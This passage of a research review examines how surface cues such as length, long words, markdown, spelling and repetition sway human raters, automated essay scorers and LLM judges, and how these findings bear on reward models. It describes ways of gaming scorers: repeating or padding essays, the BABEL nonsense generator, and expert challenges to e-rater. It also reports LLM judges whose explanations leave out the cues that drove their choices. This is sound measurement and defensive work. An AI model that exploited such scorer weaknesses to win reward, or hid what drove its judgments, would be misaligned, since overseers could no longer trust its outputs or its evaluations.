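The complex versions may really have been worse because the synonyms from the thesaurus fit poorly, so Oppenheimer tested this by reversing the procedure. He took a dissertation abstract full of long words and replaced them with shorter synonyms from the same thesaurus. If mechanical replacement spoils a text, the simplified abstract should also have been rated lower. Instead, readers rated its author more intelligent than the original's (4.80 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.44). He also compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Readers of the simpler one thought the author more intelligent, whether or not they knew who he was, although its translator may simply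 have been better.

The individual results are less secure than the paper suggests. It reports the difference between the three versions of the application essay as significant at the 0.05 level, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The main reason to believe the effect is that it appeared in the same direction with three kinds of text and with replacements made both ways.

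The same problem affects Oppenheimer's claim that long words hurt good and bad essays alike. He used three versions of each of six essays, so each text had only about four readers. That is too few to detect the kind of difference Hake and Williams found between good and poor essays.

These experiments conflict less than they appear to, because the teachers were marking essays while Oppenheimer's students were judging the author. Rare words are also some evidence of ability in a learner of English, but in an application to study English literature they may look like showing off, and many of the student judges had used the same trick themselves. Oppenheimer adds that his findings concern needless complexity, and that a long word may help when it is the most precise one. He also expects specialists to react differently to jargon, since they read it easily and may take its absence as a sign that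 the writer is an outsider. If specialists label the technical answers in a preference dataset and the general public labels the rest, jargon could therefore raise ratings in some places and lower them in others.

### Handwriting, typing and errors

There is more evidence on presentation. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined the results of 17 papers in which teachers, trainee teachers, graduate students or college instructors marked different versions of the same work. Every feature they examined changed the marks.

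| Version expected to do worse | Number of comparisons | Average effect (d) | Chance that the other version gets the higher mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school students' work | 5 | −1.03 | 77% |
| Poor handwriting, college students' work | 4 | −0.39 | 61% |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | 65% |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | 61% |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 63% |

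The last column converts each effect to a probability, which is easier to compare with preference data. It shows how often a mark drawn at random for the better version would be higher than one drawn for the worse version. If marks for both versions follow normal distributions with the same spread, this probability is Φ(|d|/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For handwriting, spelling and grammar, it is roughly the chance that one judge gives the clean version a higher mark than another judge gives the flawed one. The share of judges who would choose the clean version if they saw both side by side could be much larger.

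The d of −0.48 in the typing row is not on quite the same scale as the d of −0.56 for grammar, because the spread of marks has different sources. Most studies of handwriting and errors gave one or two papers to many judges, so the spread comes mainly from disagreement between judges. The typing studies gave dozens of essays to a few judges, so much of the spread comes from real differences between essays. Because most of the handwriting and error studies used so few papers, it is also hard to know whether the effects would be similar for other essays.

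Poor handwriting lowered marks even though most of the judges in those studies were supposed to assess content. ETS researchers studied the effect of typing when they prepared to offer a test for new teachers both on paper and on computer. Every candidate in their study had written one essay by hand and typed another. The researchers converted each essay into the other format and had readers score both versions. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992) reports that the handwritten versions scored higher on average, whichever way the candidate had first produced the essay. The researchers had expected typing to raise scores, since it is easier to read than handwriting. (The study is better known from a 1994 journal article by Powers and the same colleagues.) Education Week (1994) reported a significant fall in scores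 for handwritten essays that had been typed up, and a slight rise for typed essays copied out by hand.

The ETS researchers suspected that typed essays lost marks because they looked shorter. They repeated the test with double spacing, which reduced the gap but did not remove it. In *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) mention an earlier study of theirs in which double-spaced essays scored even lower than single-spaced ones, so apparent length is not a convincing explanation for the gap.

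Russell and Tao then tested other explanations with 60 essays by eighth-grade students in Massachusetts. Eight raters scored them in four formats, and no rater saw the same essay twice. The maximum score was 20.

| Format | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original handwriting | 15.30 |
| Typed in Times New Roman | 14.02 |
| Typed, with the spelling corrected | 14.83 |
| Typed in a font that imitates handwriting | 15.75 |

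Typing an essay lowered its score by 1.28 points, and correcting the spelling raised it again by 0.81. That fits the idea that mistakes are easier to see in print, although the effect of correcting the spelling was not statistically significant. Raters in Russell and Tao's earlier study gave two other reasons for scoring typed essays lower. They expected typed work to be a finished version, so they blamed mistakes on careless proofreading, and some felt closer to a writer whose handwriting they could see.

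The imitation handwriting removed the penalty for typing, but it also made the essays harder to read. Four of the eight raters complained that it was very difficult to read or tired their eyes, and one wrote that the best she or he could do was "scan for predictable features". Scores can stop depending on format because judges have stopped reading carefully, which seems to have happened here.

In one of Oppenheimer's experiments, students gave the writer of an application essay a lower average rating for intelligence if they read it in a hard-to-read italic font (4.04) than if they read it in Times New Roman (4.50). Oppenheimer's explanation is that people take difficulty in reading as a sign that something is wrong with the writer. To test this, he gave 27 other students an essay printed either normally or by a printer low on toner. The faint copy was harder to read, but the reason was obvious.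 Students who read it rated the writer more intelligent, at 5.0 on average against 4.0 for the normal copy. They had apparently overcorrected for the bad printing. The sample is small, but the result is a reason for caution about simply telling labellers to ignore a cue, since they might overcorrect too.

It is doubtful that typing still lowers marks. In a follow-up study, *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, Powers and Farnum (1997) found that the penalty was already slight and that it made no difference whether raters read essays on a screen or on paper. If the penalty arose because raters expected more of typed work, it should shrink when every candidate types. The effect of formatting in chatbot answers could change in a similar way, because judges may see bold headings as a sign of care when few answers have them but as a default when all do.

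### How one trait spreads to others

A teacher may fairly deduct marks for bad spelling. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) use the term "halo effect" only when spelling also lowers the mark for something independent of it. The independence matters because spelling can be bad enough to make an argument hard to follow, in which case a lower mark for the argument may be fair.

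Jansen and colleagues tested this with four English essays by school students, two strong and two weak, each 450 to 465 words long. They made two versions of each, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per hundred words and one with seven. They based the higher rate on the number of errors they found in real students' essays. Fifty-one trainee teachers gave each essay an overall mark and separate marks on seven scales, including grammar, vocabulary, support for arguments, and the introduction and conclusion. The extra errors lowered the marks on almost every scale, although only one scale was meant to cover spelling and punctuation.

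Separate marks did not prevent the halo effect, but they made it visible. The effect is hidden in preference data, which record only that a labeller rejected an answer. The labeller may have rejected it for its clumsy wording while believing they rejected it for weak reasoning.

*Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) is often cited for a stronger claim, that errors lower content marks even when judges have a rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn wrote two essays on economic globalisation. One was elegant but did not properly answer the question, and the other answered it fully but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Education and business students each marked one essay, first without a rubric and then with a rubric that gave only 10 of the 100 marks to mechanics. The table shows the rubric marks.

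| Rubric category | Elegant essay, question not answered | Full answer, 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (25) | 16.55 | 13.52 |
| Synthesis of argument (25) | 17.86 | 15.43 |
| Answer to the question (25) | 18.15 | 16.05 |
| Sources (15) | 8.65 | 9.29 |
| Mechanics (10) | 7.00 | 4.47 |

The marks for sources are the most striking. The elegant essay indisputably cited nothing, yet it received more than half the available marks for sources. Its style seems to have persuaded many judges that it must be sound in other respects.

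The comparison between the two essays is much less convincing. They differed in content as well as errors, so we can't tell how many marks were lost because of the errors. With the rubric, education students gave the elegant essay 68 and the other one 59, but business students gave them almost the same mark, 58 and 59. Without the rubric, business students preferred the essay that answered the question, by 73 to 68. There is also an unexplained discrepancy between the 287 ratings behind the elegant essay's category averages and the 156 people in the two groups that marked it. The overall averages for those 156 people combine to about 63, well below the 68 reported for all 287 ratings. The experiment by Jansen and colleagues is better evidence that errors affect other marks, because both versions of each essay had the same content.

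### People judging AI answers

Spelling and grammar errors had the most consistent effect of any cue in the essay experiments. In Graham and colleagues' review, judges scored the version with errors lower in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth showed almost no difference. The judges included practising teachers, trainees and college instructors. The effects of length, heavy style and long words depended much more on who was judging, and could even reverse.

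This makes essay research hard to apply to chatbots. Current chatbots rarely misspell words, so the best-established effect, that of spelling errors, has little influence on preference data. Their answers do vary in other cues, such as length and style, but groups of judges disagree about those. A developer therefore can't assume that crowdworkers share the preferences of ETS raters, or that one group of labellers shares those of another.

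There are far fewer controlled experiments on AI answers than on essays. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2023), prepared answers with deliberate flaws and had people and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. This resembles the results for essays, but the ranking depends on how serious the researchers made each flaw, and there is no natural way to compare the seriousness of a wrong date with that of a wrong verb ending.

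Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own annotations. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. However, the models wrote each answer afresh, so the content varied along with the tone. The comparison also relies on the researchers' annotations, as Fleckenstein and colleagues relied on expert scores, but these annotations are a firmer standard than an essay score because anyone can check a factual claim against a reliable source.

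The clearest experiment on length comes from Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). They showed people a language model's answers to questions with known correct answers, along with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Participants judged correctness and did not choose between answers, so the result doesn't show how often people would prefer the longer answer. But it avoids the main weakness of the essay experiments on length, because accuracy was measured against known answers instead of the opinion of another judge, who might also have been impressed by a long text.

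## Experiments on automated scorers that change only the surface

Surface experiments are easier to run on a program than on people. A program's score for the second version of an essay isn't affected by having scored the first, so researchers can have it score both and compare the scores. They can also make changes that would be too obvious to try on a human rater. For example, it is hard to lengthen an essay without adding content, but researchers can do it by pasting a second copy of the essay after the first.

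The drawback is that researchers rarely ask people to mark the altered essays too, so they have to argue that a change shouldn't have raised the score. That is easy to argue when an essay's text was repeated, but harder when its vocabulary was made richer.

### Longer words in feature-based software

Two of e-rater's features measure vocabulary by the rarity and length of words, so long, rare words should raise its scores. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) tested this with GRE essays in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) summarises the experiment. A program replaced up to 5 per cent of the words, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

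The new words would almost always have changed an essay's unrounded score, because e-rater calculates a weighted sum and longer words change one of its terms. The researchers presumably compared scores in whole points, so small changes would not show. If the other 10 to 20 per cent of essays each gained one point, the average gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points, or less if some lost a point.

Perelman objects that replacing 5 per cent of the words is a very small change, only ten words in a 200-word essay. The way e-rater measures vocabulary supports him. One of its measures is average word length, which rises by only 0.15 letters when one word in twenty is replaced by a word three letters longer. Its measure of word rarity may change even less. The software's name for it, NWF_MEDIAN, suggests that it is the median word frequency, which hardly changes when one word in twenty becomes rarer. Oppenheimer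 replaced a far larger share of the words in his experiments on human readers.

Replacing only a few words fits the strategy Bejar and colleagues had in mind, in which a candidate memorises a list of substitutions and applies them during the test. Few candidates could do this for every sentence. A language model in training can change its whole vocabulary if that raises the reward, so the result is less reassuring about reward models than about exams.

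Small effects can also add up. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), an ETS patent, describes tests of three scoring programs on answers to ten questions. Repeating an answer two extra times raised the average score by 0.18 points on the program it affected most. The inventors then combined repetition with words from the question and from an academic word list. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised that program's average score by more than one point.

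Choosing the best of many combinations overstates how much a typical candidate would gain. But it resembles training fairly well, because an optimiser also tries many variations and keeps those that score well.

### Repeated text in a fine-tuned language model

A fine-tuned language model learns its own features, which could make it harder or easier to fool than a program that uses features chosen by people. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested one such model at ETS. They trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to predict human marks on 15,528 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12. On 10,356 other essays, it agreed with human raters at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.87, above the 0.70 threshold for operational use.

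Ravindran and Choi then altered the test essays in seven ways and scored them again.

| Change to the essay | Average change in score (scale of 1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Whole essay repeated once | +0.93 |
| Whole essay repeated twice | +1.28 |
| Three fancy but meaningless sentences added | −0.05 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Words typical of low-scoring essays added, mostly misspellings | −0.13 |
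| Blocks of text between line breaks shuffled | −0.06 |
| All words shuffled | −2.10 |

Scores fell sharply when words were shuffled, which is an improvement on Page's program, which largely ignored word order. Shuffling the larger blocks made almost no difference. Ravindran and Choi suggest that the model may be insensitive to the order of an argument, but this shuffling would have left an essay with no line breaks unchanged.

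Repetition raised the scores of almost every kind of essay. After one repetition, nearly 80 per cent of essays gained at least one point. After two, the average gain was between 1.12 and 1.49 points for essays that human raters had scored 1 to 4, 0.71 for those scored 5, and almost nothing for those scored 6.

The best essays gained little because their scores were already near the top of the scale, but that doesn't explain why the gain for essays with a 6 fell from 0.27 with one repetition to 0.01 with two. These essays were probably long already, and three copies may have been longer than anything in the training data. If so, the model's preference for length weakens at extreme lengths, which would do little to stop it from favoring answers that are only twice as long as they should be.

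Ravindran and Choi conclude that the model is fairly robust to fancy filler, but their test is too small to show this, for much the same reason that Perelman gave about long words. The three sentences contain only 26 words. Repeating a 400-word essay added 0.93 points, and at that rate 26 words would add only 0.06 points even if they counted fully toward length. The score fell by 0.05, so the model seems to have penalised the nonsense slightly. A few hundred words of plausible filler might still raise the score, and a candidate or a chatbot is more likely to produce that than an exact copy.

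High agreement with human raters did not reveal the problem, because few students submit an essay with its full text repeated. Ravindran and Choi note that a simple check would catch exact repetition. They call the study preliminary and tested only one model, but the failure is large and common enough to matter even if other models did better.

An earlier experiment tried to measure how much neural scorers depend on length by altering the scorer instead of the essays. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, began with a simple network that turns each word into a list of numbers and averages the lists over the essay. They then divided the sum of the lists by the average length of essays on the same question, instead of by the essay's own length. This made the numbers larger for longer essays, so the network could use length directly.

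On a standard set of American school essays, where length and score correlated at .70, the change raised kappa from .736 to .766. The best earlier neural scorer had reached .764 with a much more complicated design. The change did not help on TOEFL essays, where the correlation was .59. Jeon and Strube took this as evidence that part of the success of earlier neural scorers might come from length.

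Their results for individual questions make this explanation less convincing. About 70 per cent of the improvement came from one of the eight questions in the school essays, on which kappa rose from .536 to .706. They report that it was the only question on which length had a rather low correlation with the score. The experiment still shows that a network with direct access to length can match a more complicated one.

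### Padding and spelling in a system built on prompted models

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, repeated the duplication test on a newer kind of scorer and got the opposite result. Their system scores a situational judgment test, in which students explain how they would handle a problem such as a quarrel between two friends who lead a group project. The test is meant to measure personal and professional skills, including collaboration, not writing quality.

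The system first uses GPT-5-series models to check a response for relevant behaviour, such as proposing a way to resolve the quarrel. A regression fitted to human ratings then turns the results into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, so they have an interest in showing that the system works.

The researchers added four kinds of text to 545 responses and had the system score them again. Here d measures the difference in scores between the altered responses and the originals.

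| Text added | Average length (words) | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| A copy of the response | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill the question tests | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Restating the scenario made the responses 77 per cent longer and left the average score almost unchanged. This is the most useful test for chatbots, because repeating the user's question at the start of an answer is a familiar form of padding.

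The stock sentence was a promise to handle the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner". Unlike the other additions, it describes behaviour that the test is meant to reward, so a human rater might also have given it some credit. It narrowed the spread of scores more than any other addition, which suggests that weak responses gained the most. This is a concern because anyone can memorise the sentence without having the skill. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence and say that combinations need further study.

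Spelling errors had little effect until they were very frequent. Walsh and Ivan changed, deleted or inserted characters at random. Altering 30 per cent of characters lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98, although at that rate only about one five-letter word in six survives intact. At 40 per cent, the average fell to 2.24. The human judges in Jansen and colleagues' experiment were far more sensitive to errors but, unlike this system, they were marking the quality of the writing.

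Vocabulary and sentence structure had a small effect on scores. Walsh and Ivan asked a language model to rewrite the responses at different reading levels while keeping the meaning. They measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which combines sentence length and syllables per word. The average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions, at about third-grade level, to 3.22 for the most complex, at about first-year college level.

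They call the differences very small or negligible for versions up to about six grades apart, which is fair. But across the full range, the scores rise almost steadily, by a total of a third of a point. The simplest versions also had fewer words than the most complex ones (42 against 49), so the rewriting may have removed some content.

Walsh and Ivan suggest that systems based on large language models may avoid the problem of rewarding length, but their comparison with the DeBERTa study can't establish this because too much else differs. Ravindran and Choi's DeBERTa model scored essays for writing quality, while Walsh and Ivan's system scored responses of about 54 words for evidence of social skills. A model trained on essay marks may score a duplicated essay as a developed argument, but duplicating a response adds no new behaviour for Walsh and Ivan's system to detect.

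### Markdown and length in LLM judges

Most LLM judges of chatbot answers have no such checklist. A developer shows the judge two answers and asks which is better. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language models pairs of answers with the same content, for which the correct verdict was a tie, and measured bias as

b = P(judge chooses the answer with the cue) − P(judge chooses the other answer)

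Ties count for neither side. The value of b is 1 for a judge that always chooses the answer with the cue, −1 for one that always chooses the other answer, and 0 for one with no preference. A b of 0.76 could mean that the judge chose the answer with the cue 88 per cent of the time and the other answer 12 per cent, or that it chose the answer with the cue 76 per cent of the time and declared a tie in the remaining 24 per cent.

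To measure style bias, Soumik used 50 questions and two versions of each answer, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders. For 30 of the pairs, two people also chose the answer they would rather read and use. To measure verbosity bias, Soumik had a language model expand answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts.

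| Judge | Style bias (markdown over prose) | Verbosity bias (longer over shorter) | Chose markdown in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | | | 57% |

Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04. Soumik reports that style bias was larger than verbosity bias for every model, but for Llama it was slightly smaller. The tests ran between April and June 2025, so the models are now old. The results are a better guide to how much judges can differ than to the size of the bias in a current judge.

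The evidence on length is weaker than the evidence on markdown. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error for b can be as large as 0.28, so Claude may not actually prefer short answers, and GPT-4o may not be close to neutral. Soumik also cut 25 long answers to about 40 per cent of their length to test whether the judges could recognise the complete version. They chose it 88 to 100 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that Claude and GPT-4o recognise missing content. It is weaker evidence for the other three, because a judge that just liked long answers would make the same choices.

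Some of the preference for markdown may be justified. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude both had a style bias of 1.00 on mathematics questions, but 0.25 and 0.00 respectively on creative writing. Numbered steps are more useful in a calculation than in a story, and a judge that had learned this would show the same pattern.

The comparison with people was meant to settle whether the preference was a bias. It helps, but it is very small, and one of the two annotators was Soumik. One annotator chose markdown 63 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and they agreed on only 53 per cent of the pairs, so their preferences were far from clear. Soumik puts the margin of error for their average at about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be 70 per cent. That is close to Llama's 73 per cent, but Llama rated most of the remaining pairs as ties and chose prose only 3 per cent of the time.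 The two Gemini models differ from the annotators by more than sampling error in the human figure can explain.

The annotators saw finished headings and bullet points, while a language model receives only the markdown symbols that produce them. A person may prefer the formatted answer because it is easier to read, but the model's preference presumably comes from training and may not match what human readers would find useful.

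### Cues that explanations leave out

LLM judges can explain their choices, so reading the explanations might be an easy way to look for bias. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave six older judge models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with a false label on each text. For example, one text in a pair might be labeled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

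They measured a label's effect by how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label than when it had the other one. They also counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label. The table gives some of the more striking results, including one where the label had almost no effect.

| Labels | Judge | Texts | Effect (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the label |
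|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Human or language model | Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Labels for date and education often had large effects, while labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. Averaged over all labels and judges, the effect was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, but the judges mentioned the label in only 2 per cent of their explanations for stories and 10 per cent for factual answers.

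An explanation that leaves out a cue is therefore poor evidence that the cue had no effect. The last row of the table shows the reverse error, where Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity in its explanations although ethnicity hardly affected its choices. A developer who searched the explanations for suspicious words would have wrongly flagged ethnicity and missed several real biases.

The judges may have failed to mention the dates partly because the researchers asked for a brief reason and told them to consider correctness and clarity. The date labels are also separate from the text, unlike length or layout, so the experiment doesn't show how often judges fail to mention those. It does show that a developer can't rule out a bias towards length just because judges cite accuracy in their explanations.

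### Training, architecture and instructions

Training is the most likely reason Soumik's judges differed. All five are large language models of broadly similar design and received the same pairs and short instructions, yet their style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. The companies don't publish enough about their training data to confirm that training is the cause. Movva and colleagues found that people prefer structured formatting, and optimisation can enlarge that preference. This is a plausible reason why a judge could choose markdown far more often than the people whose choices were used to train it.

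The training target matters for essay scorers too. Ravindran and Choi trained their model to reproduce overall marks for writing, which tend to be higher for longer essays. However, training on human ratings does not always lead to a reward for length. Walsh and Ivan also fitted their regression to human ratings, but its only inputs were the first stage's findings about a student's behaviour. Without a word count, the regression could not reward length directly, even if the raters liked long responses. Length could still have influenced the first stage.

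The clearest effect of architecture seems to be that a design that bases the final score on a short list of judgments gives surface cues fewer ways to affect it than a network that can use anything in the text. But the list itself can include surface cues, as e-rater's does with word length. Cahill and colleagues also report that Higgins and Heilman, who compared three programs for scoring short answers in a 2014 study, concluded that design and configuration alone were not enough to estimate how easily a program could be fooled.

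Instructions also affect the judges' biases, though not always as intended. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before choosing, Claude's style bias fell from 0.68 to 0.49, but GPT-4o's verbosity bias rose from −0.04 to 0.26.

Repetition raised the scores from DeBERTa and lowered those from Walsh and Ivan's system, but the reason is unclear because the two differ in training, architecture and instructions. A better comparison would give the same essays, each in a single and a repeated version, to three scorers: a fine-tuned model, a language model with a holistic rubric, and a language model that passes a checklist to a regression. Developers can already test their own scorers with repeated essays, because these need no new human marks.

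## Deliberate attempts to fool essay-scoring software

In an experiment on surface cues, researchers make the same change to many ordinary essays and report the average effect. In a challenge test, someone chooses text to make the scoring program fail. They can combine tricks and drop the ones that don't work, so they are searching for the worst case.

One essay that fools the program shows that it can fail, but not how often it does, because ordinary candidates don't write essays designed to fool it. An unsuccessful attempt shows even less, since a more persistent challenger might have succeeded.

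How often a trick is used matters a great deal in an exam, because a trick that no candidate can carry out does no harm. Rarity is less reassuring for a reward model, because training can make a rare failure common.

### Experts against e-rater

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited writing experts to trick the program into giving essays higher or lower scores than they deserved. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes the researchers' summary of the study. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, students, and writing assessment specialists from ETS itself. The researchers told them how e-rater worked in general, including which techniques it used and which cue words it searched for. They asked each participant to write two essays on each of two GRE questions, one that e-rater would overrate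 and one that it would underrate, and to explain why each should work.

The researchers had two trained readers score each essay by the usual GRE criteria, and used the readers' average as the standard for judging e-rater's score. The readers knew the general purpose of the study, which may have made them suspicious of odd essays, but they didn't know what any writer intended. Their scores were within a point of each other on 92 per cent of the essays.

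The experts submitted 63 essays and made a prediction for 54 of them.

| Writer's aim | Essays | Prediction correct | Gap of at least 1 point | Gap of at least 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score too high | 30 | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| Score too low | 24 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The count of correct predictions includes gaps of only half a point, which mean little because the two readers gave different scores to almost half the essays. If only gaps of a full point or more are counted, the writers raised the score in two-thirds of their attempts and lowered it in a quarter.

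The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times. Repetition also fooled the software when a writer reworded the first sentence of a paragraph, replaced a few key words and reordered the remaining sentences, which would get past a check for exact copies. Other essays that fooled the software rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic, but contained words relevant to the topic and complex sentences.

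Lowering a score was probably harder because the writer had to produce an essay that readers would admire but that lacked the features e-rater rewards. Writing a bad essay with those features is much easier.

The version of e-rater then in use also gave very high and very low scores less often than people did, as the same researchers had found in a study of essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students. A writer could therefore get a misleading score without any trick, by writing very badly or very well, and most people find it easier to write very badly. This may account for some of the successes in the first row of the table.

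In that earlier study, too, good agreement on ordinary essays was a poor guide to a program's weaknesses. E-rater was within a point of a human rater 93 per cent of the time on ordinary essays, but only about 65 per cent of the time on the challenge essays. Agreement between human raters fell much less, from 99 to 92 per cent.

Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if an important test relied on it alone. ETS later added filters for essays that were off topic or kept repeating the same content words, and began using e-rater for GRE scores in 2008. Repetition was still a problem for at least one newer model, the DeBERTa scorer that ETS researchers tested in 2025.

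### Essays without meaning

Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the BABEL (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language) generator in 2014. A user enters one to three keywords, and the program produces a meaningless essay with long words, linking phrases and hardly any spelling mistakes. The team based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's published description of e-rater and needed only four weekly meetings to build it.

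The team got high scores from all four scoring programs it could test, including e-rater. It could not test Pearson's program because a Pearson executive refused to give Perelman access. Companies can limit scrutiny this way. Perelman could test e-rater only because ETS sold access to a GRE practice site where the program scored essays without a human rater.

The generator normally wrote about 500 words, but the practice site accepted up to 1,000, so Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs together. He submitted 38 essays, 19 for each of the two GRE writing tasks. Sixteen received the top score of 6, and none scored below 4. One essay that scored 6 contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

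Perelman does not seem to have reported only the successes. He writes in *BABEL Generator* that there were twenty pairs, and that he reported every score except one for each task, which was missing.

Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman treats this as evidence that e-rater rewards length, but his article doesn't give the lengths of the other 22 essays. If most of them were just as long, length can't explain why some essays scored 6 and others 4 or 5. ETS researchers later provided better evidence by scoring a much larger set of BABEL essays without doubling their length. Most of those received a 4 or a 5. Length is a likely reason for the difference, although the two sets also used different questions.

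The BABEL essays show that e-rater could give its top score to an essay that made no sense, but not that a candidate could write such an essay in an exam. The GRE allowed 30 minutes per essay, so a candidate without the generator would have had to write 32 words of grammatical nonsense a minute. A more realistic candidate would write a sensible essay and add padding and memorised long words. The BABEL essays can't be used to measure how much that would raise the score, because they have every rewarded feature at once and in extreme amounts.

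### The detector and the dispute over it

ETS responded by building a detector for such essays. Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions from three tests and collected about 97,000 essays by real candidates on the same questions. They chose real essays with e-rater scores similar to those of the BABEL essays, so the detector could not succeed just by separating high scores from low ones.

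Cahill and colleagues built the detector from e-rater's own features, which by 2016 also included measures of sentence variety, grammaticality, coherence and the use of source material. The detector was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether an essay came from BABEL. When tested on the fifth of the essays held out from training, it identified all 21,851 BABEL essays and flagged none of the 19,409 real ones.

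The rare, long words that helped a BABEL essay score well also made it detectable. Cahill and colleagues compared BABEL essays with candidates' essays using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For word rarity, it was 1.00 on all five writing tasks. E-rater's weighted sum gives credit for rare words whether or not any candidate writes that way, but the detector could learn that no candidate in its training data wrote that way.

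Cahill and colleagues then ran the detector on 434,656 other essays from real tests to look for false alarms. It flagged 90 essays across the five tasks, or about one in 4,800. Their summary reports 76, but that is the number for one task. Human raters had given 58 of the 90 a zero or marked them as impossible to score, and had given 31 a score of 1 and one a 2. A false alarm would therefore rarely have affected a good writer, and in an important test it would only have sent the essay to another human rater.

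The perfect detection rate is less impressive than the low false-alarm rate, because the nonsense essays used for training and testing came from the same generator. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays with some nonsense among reasonable sentences may be harder to detect, but add that such essays might also be less effective at fooling e-rater.

The detector also does not change the score. The 2016 version of e-rater gave BABEL essays somewhat lower scores than the 2014 version did, but these were still far higher than the essays deserved. Perelman reads the published charts as showing that BABEL essays on the two GRE tasks now received a mixture of 3s and 4s, and that about three-quarters of those for a teachers' test still scored 5. On a task that asked learners of English to compare two sources, almost all the BABEL essays still scored 5.

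Perelman calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem", since no candidate could use BABEL during a test. He thinks it recognises BABEL's essays, but e-rater still gives higher scores for length and rare words. He predicts that e-rater will almost certainly miss students who use the same strategies themselves.

He is right that detecting an extreme essay doesn't correct the score of a moderately padded one. His prediction about students is plausible, but he didn't test it. One essay that the detector flagged is slight evidence against it. The candidate called a reading passage "the perusing entry" and possible methods "conceivable" ones, apparently by replacing ordinary words with synonyms. But the essay was also very poor, so the detector might not catch a competent writer doing the same thing.

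Cahill and colleagues also measured how closely related the words in an essay are, which comes closer to what BABEL essays lack. They represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words it usually appears with, calculated how similar the lists were for every pair of content words in an essay, and averaged the results. A text about one subject should have a higher average than a text made of unrelated words. On the TOEFL opinion task, real essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL essays 0.093, with almost no overlap. On the task with two sources, the averages were 0.103 and 0.093, with considerable overlap. Even a perfect version of this measure would miss an essay lengthened by repeating it, because repetition doesn't lower the average.

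ETS's other defence was that e-rater did not decide scores alone in its live tests. In 2020 Perelman quoted ETS's description of GRE scoring, in which a trained human rater scored every essay before e-rater did. If the two scores were close, the candidate received the average of the two. If they weren't, a second person scored the essay and e-rater's score didn't count. So if the first rater had given a BABEL essay a 1 and e-rater had given it a 5, the two human raters would have decided the final score.

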